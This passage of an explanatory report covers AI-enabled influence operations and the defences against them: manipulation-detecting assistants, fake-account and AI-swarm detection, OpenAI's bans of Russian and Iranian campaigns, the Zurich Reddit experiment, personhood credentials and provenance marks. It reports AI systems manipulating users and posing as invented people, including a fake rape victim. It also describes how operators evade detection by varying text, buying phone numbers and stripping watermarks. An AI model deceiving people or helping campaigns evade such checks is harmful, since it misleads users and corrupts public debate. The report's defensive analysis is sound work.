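Two coders who checked a sample of the AI Watchdog conversations agreed much better, with a κ of 0.78 on whether a reply was manipulative. That chatbot's five tactics were fairly blatant, and its instructions closely matched the definitions. DISARM's chatbot could choose among 17 tactics, and the researchers had deliberately made it subtle. If trained people can't agree on which replies are manipulative, it is hard to build a reliable detector or even measure its accuracy.

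### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

An assistant could also argue back. The classic evidence that this can work is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In this study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims true.

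In later work, the same researchers found that the model achieved little when it had to argue without facts. Boissin and colleagues found that the effect doesn't depend on whether people think they are talking to an AI, which also suggests that the facts are essential.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it, depending on its instructions. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase. GPT-4o also became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A propagandist would not give that instruction, but an assistant that caught false claims for the user could partly enforce the same limit.

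### Selective use of true facts

A weaker model can realistically check claims, because it can look up a fact even if it would never have used that fact in an argument itself. The AI that beat champion debaters made far more checkable claims than most people would bother to verify, but software could check them all.

A persuader can get round an assistant that checks facts by saying only true things. Suppose there are 20 good facts in favour of a policy and 20 against it, and the persuader presents 12 of the favourable ones. The assistant checks all 12 and finds no errors, which may make the one-sided case more convincing.

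To help, the assistant would have to supply the facts a message leaves out. It would need enough knowledge of the subject to name the strongest points on the other side, but it would not need to understand the persuader's strategy. A model somewhat weaker than the persuader's could probably do this for a long-running debate such as the death penalty. It would struggle with a new or technical question where the persuader has evidence that it lacks. Neither prototype tested whether an assistant can supply missing facts. The closest case is AI Watchdog's biased hotel advice, but the imbalance there was visible in the text.

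An assistant might also remove some of an AI persuader's advantage by condensing long replies, without having to detect anything. This is speculative, but the AI in the British experiments lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed.

### False alarms

AI Watchdog's detector matched the script on 92% of replies when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. For people who saw the dismissible alert, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 4.1 of the 18 ordinary ones, so about a third of the alerts were false. The chatbot may sometimes have been manipulative without instructions, but the human coders found this in only 2% of the ordinary replies they checked.

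The proportion of false alerts would be much higher if manipulation were rare. If 10 in every 1,000 replies were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, the assistant would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 224 of the 990 ordinary replies. About 96% of its alerts would be false, and users would soon ignore them, as they do other repeated warnings.

How rare manipulation is depends on the definition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the DarkBench benchmark, in which roughly half of conversations across 14 models contained tactics like these. With a definition that broad, fewer alerts would count as false, but many would concern ordinary flattery that users don't mind.

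False alarms can also turn people against good advice. DISARM's chatbot always had a harmful aim, so the experiment didn't test how people react when an honest chatbot is wrongly tagged. Instructing the detector that persuasive claims can be true may reduce false alarms, as it did when Guo and colleagues gave a language model that instruction.

### Relying on the assistant

People who trust an assistant to catch manipulation may stop looking for it themselves and assume that any message it doesn't flag is safe. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could make people feel safe talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave. An assistant may also share the persuader's blind spots if developers trained both on similar data.

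A biased or compromised assistant would be worse than none. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their own monitor as a second layer of persuasion and call for independent audits. They also want the monitor to run on the user's device, because a company that watched people's conversations could learn who is easiest to influence. Their prototype still relies on a model hosted by the researchers.

Meta's Scam Alert shows how a company can rule out some forms of tampering. Before phones can download a new version of the model, Meta records that version's digital fingerprint in a public log whose past entries nobody can alter. The phone rejects any model that doesn't match its entry. It also requests the model anonymously, so Meta can't send one person a special version. Meta also publishes the model, so outside researchers can test what it flags.

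These checks can't guarantee fairness, because a public model that is identical for everyone can still be biased. Bias is manageable when the assistant checks for scams, because nearly everyone agrees on what a scam is. People disagree much more about which political messages are manipulative, and a government that controlled the assistant could have it flag the opposition's arguments. Tang argues that private companies, rather than the state, should run message-checking tools, with some public oversight.

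Few people may install an assistant. AppGoblin's *Message Checker* page puts the app at 1.1 million installs. Even if all were in Taiwan, that would be about 5% of the population, and some users will have deleted the app since. The people who most need help may also be the least likely to look for it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's lead more often and noticed less manipulation, though the researchers measured trust only after the chats. Building the assistant into phones or messaging apps and switching it on by default would reach those people, but would also give a few large companies a say in which arguments millions of people see marked as manipulative.

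## Finding and removing networks of fake accounts

An assistant that checks one message at a time cannot tell whether fifty accounts that agree with each other belong to fifty different people. The company running the social network has a better chance, because it can see when and from where every account logs in. In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, and in October OpenAI banned the operators of a Russian and an Iranian campaign from ChatGPT. The accounts on X had almost no audience. The Russian and Iranian campaigns did best in real news outlets, where a search for fake accounts would not have found them.

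### From botnets to swarms

On social media, a botnet is a group of fake accounts that one operator controls with simple software. The accounts post the same text on a schedule and like each other's posts, so that a topic looks popular and the platform recommends it to more people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible successor, the AI swarm. Its accounts remember past exchanges, pursue their shared goal in different words, and adjust to people's reactions. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once.

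If 500 accounts post the same sentence at nine o'clock, a text search will find them all. But a language model can write 500 different versions, and the operator can give each account its own slang, portrait and posting hours, so that copied text and synchronised posting no longer reveal the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms of such accounts to map a social network's communities, join the most receptive ones, and test many versions of a message to see which spreads best.

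Their main worry is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a crowd of fake accounts posing as neighbours could influence them even if none of the messages were especially persuasive. A swarm could also send a journalist or politician thousands of individually written insults that look like spontaneous public anger.

Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. They document a narrower set of developments. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect the articles as training data.

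Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can remove the cost and slowness that held back human operators. Their main historical example, the 2016 Twitter operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency, was weak. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Cheaper writing does not by itself solve the problem of reaching beyond a small group of users.

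Some operators already plan this way. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese team that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. A work report that the team edited with ChatGPT recommended Facebook accounts with believable daily lives that would interact while appearing independent. The team also planned to keep backup accounts and run its accounts separately so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. People still planned and directed this, so it was not yet fully a swarm.

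### Looking for improbable similarity

Analysts generally detect coordinated accounts by finding behaviour too similar to be independent. They first choose behaviours that accounts might share, such as posting rare links, reposting within the same minute or logging in from the same device. Software then builds a network in which each account is a point and each shared behaviour strengthens the line between two points. Analysts look for improbably dense clusters, and investigators examine these for other evidence of common control.

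Suppose 10,000 links about an election circulate in a week, and two people each share 20 of them at random. On average they will have 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 links in common, so an overlap of ten would be almost impossible by chance. But real users don't choose at random. Two supporters of the same party who read the same news sites could easily share ten popular links, so a good detector gives more weight to obscure ones.

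Comparing every pair of accounts also produces false matches by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a one-in-a-billion coincidence would still occur about 500 times. A cluster of 200 accounts that all resemble each other is much less likely to arise by chance, but it could be a fan club or a protest movement. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts.

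Against swarms, Schroeder and colleagues propose continuously monitoring live traffic for unusual coordination, including accounts whose storylines gradually shift in the same direction. Platforms can also use IP addresses, login patterns and device information, which better writing does not hide. Operators can disguise these in other ways, but a separate device and connection for every account costs money. The realistic aim is therefore to make manipulation more expensive and riskier, and they do not expect detection to stop it altogether. Platforms can also search for coordination without deciding whether each post is true.

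### The base-rate problem

Fake accounts, like manipulative replies, may be rare enough for false alarms to outnumber correct ones. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users. It will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and 9,900 of the 990,000 people. Fewer than half of the flagged accounts are fake. The general formula is:

share of flagged accounts that are fake = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

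Here p is the share of accounts that are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of real users it wrongly flags. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions, for a million accounts | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are fake; the detector catches 95% of fakes and flags 1% of people | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
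| The same detector, but only 0.1% are fake | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% are fake; a stricter detector catches 70% of fakes and flags 0.1% of people | 7,000 | 990 | 88% |
| The first detector, then a second check that confirms 90% of flagged fakes and clears 95% of flagged people | 8,550 | 495 | 95% |

The second check only works this well if it uses different evidence from the first. If the detector flagged a group of activists for sharing the same links, checking whether they also share hashtags would probably confirm the mistake, while checking their devices and registration details would be more likely to clear them.

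On a large platform, even a small error rate affects many accounts. *X suspends 800m accounts in one year* (Milmo, 2026) reports that X told members of parliament it had suspended 800 million accounts in 12 months. If one in a thousand of those suspensions was a mistake, 800,000 accounts were suspended wrongly.

Schroeder and colleagues give no error rates for detectors of AI swarms. These rates are hard to measure on a live network because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts. They propose simulations as a partial answer. Researchers would build an artificial social network with a real platform's pattern of connections, posting habits and recommendation rules, release AI agents into it, and see which ones the detector caught. They would know exactly which accounts were fake. However, the agents would use only tactics the researchers had thought of, and the simulated bystanders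 might be easier to tell apart from fakes than real activists are.

Public audits could test the detectors on real accounts. Schroeder and colleagues want these audits to be compulsory because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue, which gives platforms a reason not to search for them thoroughly. Platforms that refuse to be audited could lose access to app stores or advertising markets. But the researchers warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, so the choice of auditor is important.

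### The 200,000 accounts on X

X's Safety team found a network of 200,000 accounts while investigating suspected Chinese fake accounts, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. About 200 accounts in the network posted about AI data centres, with complaints and AI-generated cartoons about household electricity prices and the strain on local grids. DiResta points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X did not say what the other accounts did or how much engagement any of them received. X also left unclear whether it had removed all the accounts, saying only that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules.

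OpenAI had already revealed more about what appears to be part of the same network. In June, nearly three months before X's announcement, it banned the Chinese team that had planned the Facebook accounts. It linked the team to a private technology company working for provincial governments. The team had used connections that hid its location and prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese to write comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. It had also used ChatGPT to edit work reports that set out its goals and methods.

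*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the network's activity and found that most of the accounts had received no engagement. Earlier networks also drew little engagement. In 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% (592,333) had no likes.

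DiResta still thinks X was right to act, since fake accounts left alone can build up credibility. But politicians were soon talking as if all 200,000 accounts had been campaigning against data centres. Many Americans have real concerns about electricity prices, and exaggerating Chinese involvement gives companies and politicians an excuse to dismiss those concerns. Announcing a removal without engagement figures can therefore help the propagandist. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may even welcome exposure because it makes people suspicious of each other.

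A removal on this scale is also unlikely to be final. Twitter suspended a Chinese spam network of about 200,000 accounts in 2019 and announced another operation with more than 170,000 accounts in 2020, according to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026). In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts, registered before X restricted sign-ups. If he is right, 200,000 accounts would be 2% to 4% of that pool.

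### A think tank and seven invented journalists

AI developers can see evidence that a social network cannot, because operators use chatbots for office work. The operators of the Russian campaign used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, in which they discussed employees' pay and whom to hire and fire. From these reports, rather than from suspicious posting, OpenAI concluded that they probably controlled the Social Research Center in Latin America, which publicly claimed to study the Indian diaspora there. They ran it through an invented director called Mia Clark. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Linvill said that the operators had used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught.

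The campaign's most successful fake needed hardly any technology and no network of fake accounts. According to the operators' reports, in May 2026 they emailed schools from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held one. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

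The operators also spread fake audio. In one clip, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the government issued a denial. Official denials and fact-checks are part of the evidence for OpenAI's high impact rating, but they don't show how many people believed the clip. OpenAI also found that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' own reports of impact are unreliable unless outside evidence confirms them.

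The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran war and draft emails offering them to editors. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets under seven false names. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one invented freelancer, Ervin B. Hoskins, appeared in a small Florida newspaper. Linvill believes that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write English that editors would accept.

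The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, which OpenAI placed in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, compared with Category 4 for the articles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, with those that get into real media tending to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is partly due to how the scale is defined, because an operation enters the upper categories by crossing into mainstream media or drawing in public figures. Many of the Iranian articles received few comments or reactions, so a Category 4 rating does not mean that readers paid much attention.

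OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities. The Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of the articles, took down the fake authors' pages. Hoskins's posts on the American site Daily Kos, in a section where anyone can post without prior review, were still online when NPR published its story.

Losing ChatGPT probably did little direct damage to the Russian operation, because the centre's unwitting employees had written most of its material. Exposure may have hurt the operation more, because those employees could now learn who had hired them and editors could check their archives for the false names. The case for bans is stronger against the Iranian operators, who depended on AI to write publishable English, but only if they cannot get the same help elsewhere.

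### When operators change tools

Some operators turn to other tools after an AI company exposes them or refuses their requests. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it calls "Stop News". OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes how the operation returned a year later and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. People linked to Chinese law enforcement continued their campaigns with other tools after ChatGPT refused some requests, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

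Those cases show operators moving between tools, but not specifically to open-weight models. Bans could not reach an operator who made that move, and short comments and translations do not require the most capable model. Defenders would also lose the internal reports from which OpenAI learned who employed the operators and what they were trying to achieve.

Social networks would lose much less, because a fake account still has to log in, post and interact with other accounts, whichever model writes its messages. Bans by AI developers therefore provide useful intelligence while they last, but they are a poor substitute for detection on the platforms.

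Schroeder and colleagues also want leading AI companies to submit their models to standardised tests of persuasiveness. Society could then know what to expect before a model is released. The tests would be less informative about swarms, because testing one model in one conversation does not measure the effect of a hundred accounts that seem to agree. They would also do little to stop an operator who had already downloaded a model.

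### What outsiders can still check

Platforms can see logins and devices, but they do not always know who is behind a network. Outside researchers can follow an operation across several platforms and check whether anyone paid attention. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform removals, often using data the platforms supplied. It later closed under political pressure, after critics portrayed its work with platforms and government agencies as censorship. DiResta has an interest in defending that work, but the missing engagement figures for X's network support the argument for outside scrutiny.

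Researchers have found ways to work with less data. Patrick Warren, who runs the Clemson group with Linvill, describes one in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The group measured the spread of fabricated stories from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 mostly by counting posts that contained certain words, instead of collecting millions of full messages. These counts can show that a story is spreading, but identifying which accounts are coordinating requires data on what each account did and when.

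Even when outsiders identify fake accounts, the platform decides whether to suspend them. In June 2024 a group of 11 organisations found 1,366 accounts on X that had posted for an operation probably linked to the Russian network Doppelganger. By early September X had suspended about half of them, according to Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices*.

Some companies routinely publish reports on the accounts they remove. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), for example, lists 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that had supported one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and criticised another. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI companies should report threats just as regularly, so that other companies can act on them.

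Schroeder and colleagues propose an international observatory through which universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions would agree on standards of evidence, give approved researchers protected access to data, and publish verified reports of incidents. National regulators could then decide on penalties. An observatory might have connected OpenAI's June findings to X's network sooner and published the network's reach as well as its size. But it would need data from the platforms, and it could not compel them to supply it unless governments passed laws.

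### When the accounts belong to real people

Propagandists can use the removal system against their opponents. Chinese operatives with thousands of fake accounts reported dissidents to social networks to get them banned, according to Briefly's *The Chinese government's ChatGPT account revealed a global operation to silence dissidents*. Some reports included fake, AI-generated screenshots of conversations. The operatives also forged American county court documents to get posts removed. A platform that automatically acts on a large number of complaints would help the operatives, so it should check whether the complaints are coordinated.

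Ordinary users make false accusations too. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that "Russian bots" supporting Germany's AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement had fallen silent. In *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, the network analysis company Graphika found no notable decline in activity. People who are confident that their opponents are bots have little reason to listen to them, and a platform that acted on the same assumption would remove real voters' accounts.

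Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordination, and provide a way to correct mistakes. Disclosure would help real people appeal, but operators of fake accounts would also learn which of their accounts the platform had flagged. A platform could reveal the decision and the general reason for it without publishing the exact signals it used.

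Platforms can also try milder measures before suspending accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest giving suspected fake engagement less weight when ranking posts and sharing out advertising revenue, and letting users choose to label or hide posts from suspected swarms. In the example with 9,500 fakes and 9,900 people, suspending every flagged account would silence more people than fakes. If the platform instead left flagged accounts' likes out of its rankings until an investigator had checked the accounts, the fakes would be much less useful for amplifying posts, and the 9,900 people could still post.

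## Proving that an account belongs to a person

On 26 April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used AI to argue with its members. The AI had posed as people with invented life stories. Social networks can try to prevent this by making users prove they are human. A strict check could make a large crowd of fake accounts about a hundred times more expensive, but it would do much less to stop an operator who needs only a few dozen, and it could harm people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

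### The experiment on r/changemyview

Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the forum had 3.8 million users. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts.

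Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation to the moderators. The researchers said that AI had written all the comments and that they had reviewed each one to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

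The AI's identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model read the other person's posting history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Tailored replies changed minds 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters.

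The comparison with humans is weak. The 137 deltas are only about 8% of the comments, so the researchers must have calculated their percentages from a smaller set. Willison notes that the AI was free to make up personal experiences, so the result may partly measure the advantage of lying. The human average also includes people who put little effort into their replies. The profiling, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, seems to have gained the researchers almost nothing.

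The forum's members had not agreed to take part in the experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared lasting damage to the forum, because members might stop trusting that they were talking to people. Reddit sent the researchers formal legal demands. The researchers' university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. Within days the researchers withdrew public access to their draft, and they abandoned the study after the backlash.

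### What Reddit changed

In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that users were human, according to a report reposted by Administrata. He gave details on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Reddit now labels the automated accounts it permits, and only asks other accounts to prove that a human runs them if they look suspicious, for instance because they post unusually fast.

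Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit started its checks with Face ID and passkeys (login keys stored on a person's device). Reddit prefers not to ask for government identity documents, but some countries and American states require them for age checks.

Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed verification. Each had a researcher behind it, and Reddit's rules allow people to write posts with AI. A researcher could have unlocked a phone for one account after another. A limit on accounts per person would have been a bigger obstacle, because a few researchers with one account each could not have posed as dozens of people.

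### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe how a site could enforce such a limit without learning anyone's name. One version works like this:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office, with evidence that is hard to fake from a distance, such as a passport.
2. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before. It can record that somebody has used the passport number without recording which credential they received.
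3. The person's phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
4. When the person joins a site, the phone proves that its private key matches one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.
5. The phone also calculates a code from the private key and the site's identity. The site stores this code and refuses to open a second account for it.

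The fourth step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works a little like a door that any of a million registered keys can open. A guard who sees someone come through knows the person has a registered key, but not which one.

Cryptographers call the code in the fifth step a nullifier:

nullifier = f(private key, site)

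The function f always gives the same nullifier for the same key and site, so the site can recognise a second attempt. Nobody can work out the key from the nullifier. A person's nullifiers on different sites are unrelated, so two sites cannot use the credential to match their users, even if they pool their records with the issuer. A site can also ban a nullifier, which stops an offender from returning under a new name.

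The scheme assumes that AI cannot appear in person at an office or break modern cryptography. Credentials should expire or require regular renewal, so that stolen or sold ones stop working.

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, because a single issuer could shut people out or misuse their data. This loosens the limit on accounts per person, since someone can open three accounts on a site that accepts credentials from three issuers. Adler and colleagues consider that acceptable because a propagandist with three accounts is a much smaller problem than one with a hundred.

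### Phone numbers, payments, documents and eye scans

The table compares personhood credentials with the checks that sites already use.

| Check | What an attacker needs | Privacy | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A throwaway number, often for less than a dollar | The same number can link a person's accounts on different sites | People without their own phone |
| Paid verification | The fee for every account; virtual cards can get round a limit of one account per card | The site or its payment company learns who paid | People with little money or no bank card |
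| Government document shown to the site | A stolen, borrowed or convincingly faked document | The site learns the person's legal identity, and a leak would expose it | About 850 million people without official identification |
| World ID | A person willing to have their eyes scanned | The site need not learn who the person is, but the user has to trust the scanner | People who cannot reach a scanner or refuse to use one |
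| Personhood credential based on a government document | A person willing to lend or sell a credential | The site learns only that the holder has a valid credential | The same 850 million, unless other issuers serve them |

Checking identity documents is less secure than it seems. AI can already produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a matching driving licence. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts whose listings imply that some have passed China's national identity check.

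World ID is the best-known biometric scheme. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face and turns the iris pattern into a code to check that the person has not signed up before. The Orb then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone, according to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. The scheme may have an advantage over identity documents because nearly everyone has an iris to scan.

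Users also have to trust the issuer, because a dishonest one could create credentials for people who do not exist. Several governments have investigated or restricted World ID's data collection, though some later lifted their restrictions. Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity hired two law firms to probe bribery* reports that the company behind World ID commissioned investigations into financial irregularities and the bribery of officials in Thailand. This supports the case for independent audits and a choice of issuers, though it is not evidence that the scans are insecure. Sam Altman co-founded the company and also runs OpenAI, where two lead authors of *Personhood credentials* worked. The paper states that it does not endorse World ID or any other scheme.

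### The price of 100,000 accounts

When a site asks for a phone number, it texts a code for the user to type in. Companies with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. A US number that X would accept cost 8 cents in late 2025, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies* (2025). Novaknown gives a price of 31 cents for October 2026. X may have become stricter, or the two figures may come from different sellers.

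The phone numbers sold for verifying fake accounts do not always work. Cambridge researchers trying to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large seller and over 90% of the time with numbers from another, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

The price of recruiting a person is much less certain. In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report that buyers in China were paying people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere as little as $30 for iris data. The company behind World ID replied that people were selling verified World IDs instead. Biometric Update noted that nobody had established whether the scans on sale were genuine or had worked. World ID's sign-up reward was worth about $50 in cryptocurrency that year, according to The Conversation, so $30 is a plausible low estimate.

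| What each account needs | Cost per account | 100,000 accounts | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone number | $0.31 | $31,000 | $16 |
| A phone number, if only one in five works and sellers give no refunds | $1.55 | $155,000 | $78 |
| A recruited person with one credential | $30 | $3 million | $1,500 |
| A recruited person who supplies credentials from three issuers for the same $30 | $10 | $1 million | About $500 |

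A government could afford $3 million, but it would also have to find 100,000 people. If each recruiter signed up 20 people a day, 100 recruiters would need 50 days, and any of the people they approached could tell a journalist. The operator would have to pay again whenever the credentials expired. Requiring a real person for each account is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI swarm with thousands of identities, although an operation the size of the Zurich experiment could buy the credentials it needed for roughly the price of a laptop.

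Governments can raise the price of phone numbers too. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face stricter rules. It cost $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the UK, which passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

National rules probably protect messaging apps better than social networks. WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's phone number, so an operator who wants to look local needs a local number. In the month before 61 national elections, prices for fake accounts rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The Cambridge researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where most users wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

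Propagandists can also avoid checks on new accounts by using old ones. In November 2026, Novaknown found Reddit accounts registered in 2022 on sale for about 56 cents each. X's former head of product believed that China's pool of millions of accounts was created before the site tightened its sign-up rules.

### Verified people who lend their accounts

Idena, a cryptocurrency network, tried to give every participant a single identity. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces its history from launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena verified that its participants were human, but hidden pools of accounts soon formed. "Puppeteers" controlled most of them and at best paid the members to prove their uniqueness from time to time. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that three entities came to control about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

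Idena rewarded its users, which gave puppeteers an obvious reason to pay people for control of their accounts. Even if a social network doesn't pay its users, a propagandist could pay them to lend their credentials. Lending would be riskier for people who had only one credential and needed it for many services, since a ban could shut them out of the site they had lent it for. That may not deter people who are poor or rarely use the site. Schroeder and colleagues add that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and recommend regulating the companies that sell manipulation.

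The owner of a verified account can also let AI write every post. Adler and colleagues accept this, and expect one misleading account to achieve little unless many others amplify it. That expectation is reasonable for an account in a fake network, but much less so for one with a large following.

Verification also does little to stop propaganda in real news outlets. The local employees of the Russian-run research centre in Latin America were real people who could all have obtained credentials. The Iranian operators who invented the freelancer Ervin B. Hoskins could have used one of their own credentials. An editor would then have known that a person was behind the email address, but not whether the name, biography or motive was genuine.

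### The case for anonymity

People living under repressive governments may be able to criticise them safely only if nobody can trace what they write. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the US Supreme Court called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Even a perfectly private credential could deter people from speaking if they do not understand the cryptography or do not believe the promise of privacy. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics, and readers might then dismiss those critics as bots.

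Adler and colleagues answer that the realistic alternative to personhood credentials may be worse. If AI accounts overwhelm social networks, governments and companies could start demanding legal names. In 2024, Chinese authorities proposed a national system that would tie online activity to legal identity. A personhood credential would give sites some protection against AI accounts without creating a record of who is behind each account.

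This only partly answers the worry about surveillance. Sites cannot use the credential to link a person's accounts, but they can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could trick users into uploading identity documents. The cryptography also does not help people who cannot get a credential. Mistaken bans would also become more serious. A wrongly suspended user can currently open another account, but a ban on the nullifier would shut that person out, possibly for as long as the credential remained valid.

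Some of these harms depend on how a site uses the credential. As with accounts flagged for coordination, a site could let everyone post but leave unverified users' likes and reposts out of its rankings. A dissident without a credential could then still publish, but would have less help reaching an audience. The credential should be optional for essential services, and people should have more than one issuer to choose from.

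### Where a picture came from

A provenance mark is information attached to a file about how it was made or edited. The main technical standard, C2PA, stores this information in a digitally signed record. A camera can sign a photograph when taking it, and an AI image generator can record that an image is synthetic. The mark does not show whether the account that posts the file belongs to a real person. A personhood credential can show that, but it contains no information about the file.

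Suppose an operator uses AI to find real people's angriest posts and has 1,000 fake accounts repost them. A provenance tool would have no synthetic content to detect, but a limit on accounts per person would hinder the operator. The credential would not help against a verified person who posts a fake video under their own name, though a provenance mark might.

Provenance marks are easy to lose. Some websites remove them from images by default to protect users' privacy, and a propagandist can do the same on purpose. People who run an open-weight model can sometimes delete the code that adds a watermark. A missing mark is therefore informative only if audiences expect authentic recordings to have one. The fake clip about La Paz's water supply could have spread without a mark, because few listeners would have expected a leaked recording to have one. A photographer could also add a personhood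 credential to a picture's provenance record to show anonymously that a human had helped to make it.

Provenance marks have more industry and legal support. By 2024 Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were backing C2PA, and Sony was developing cameras that could sign photographs. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content.

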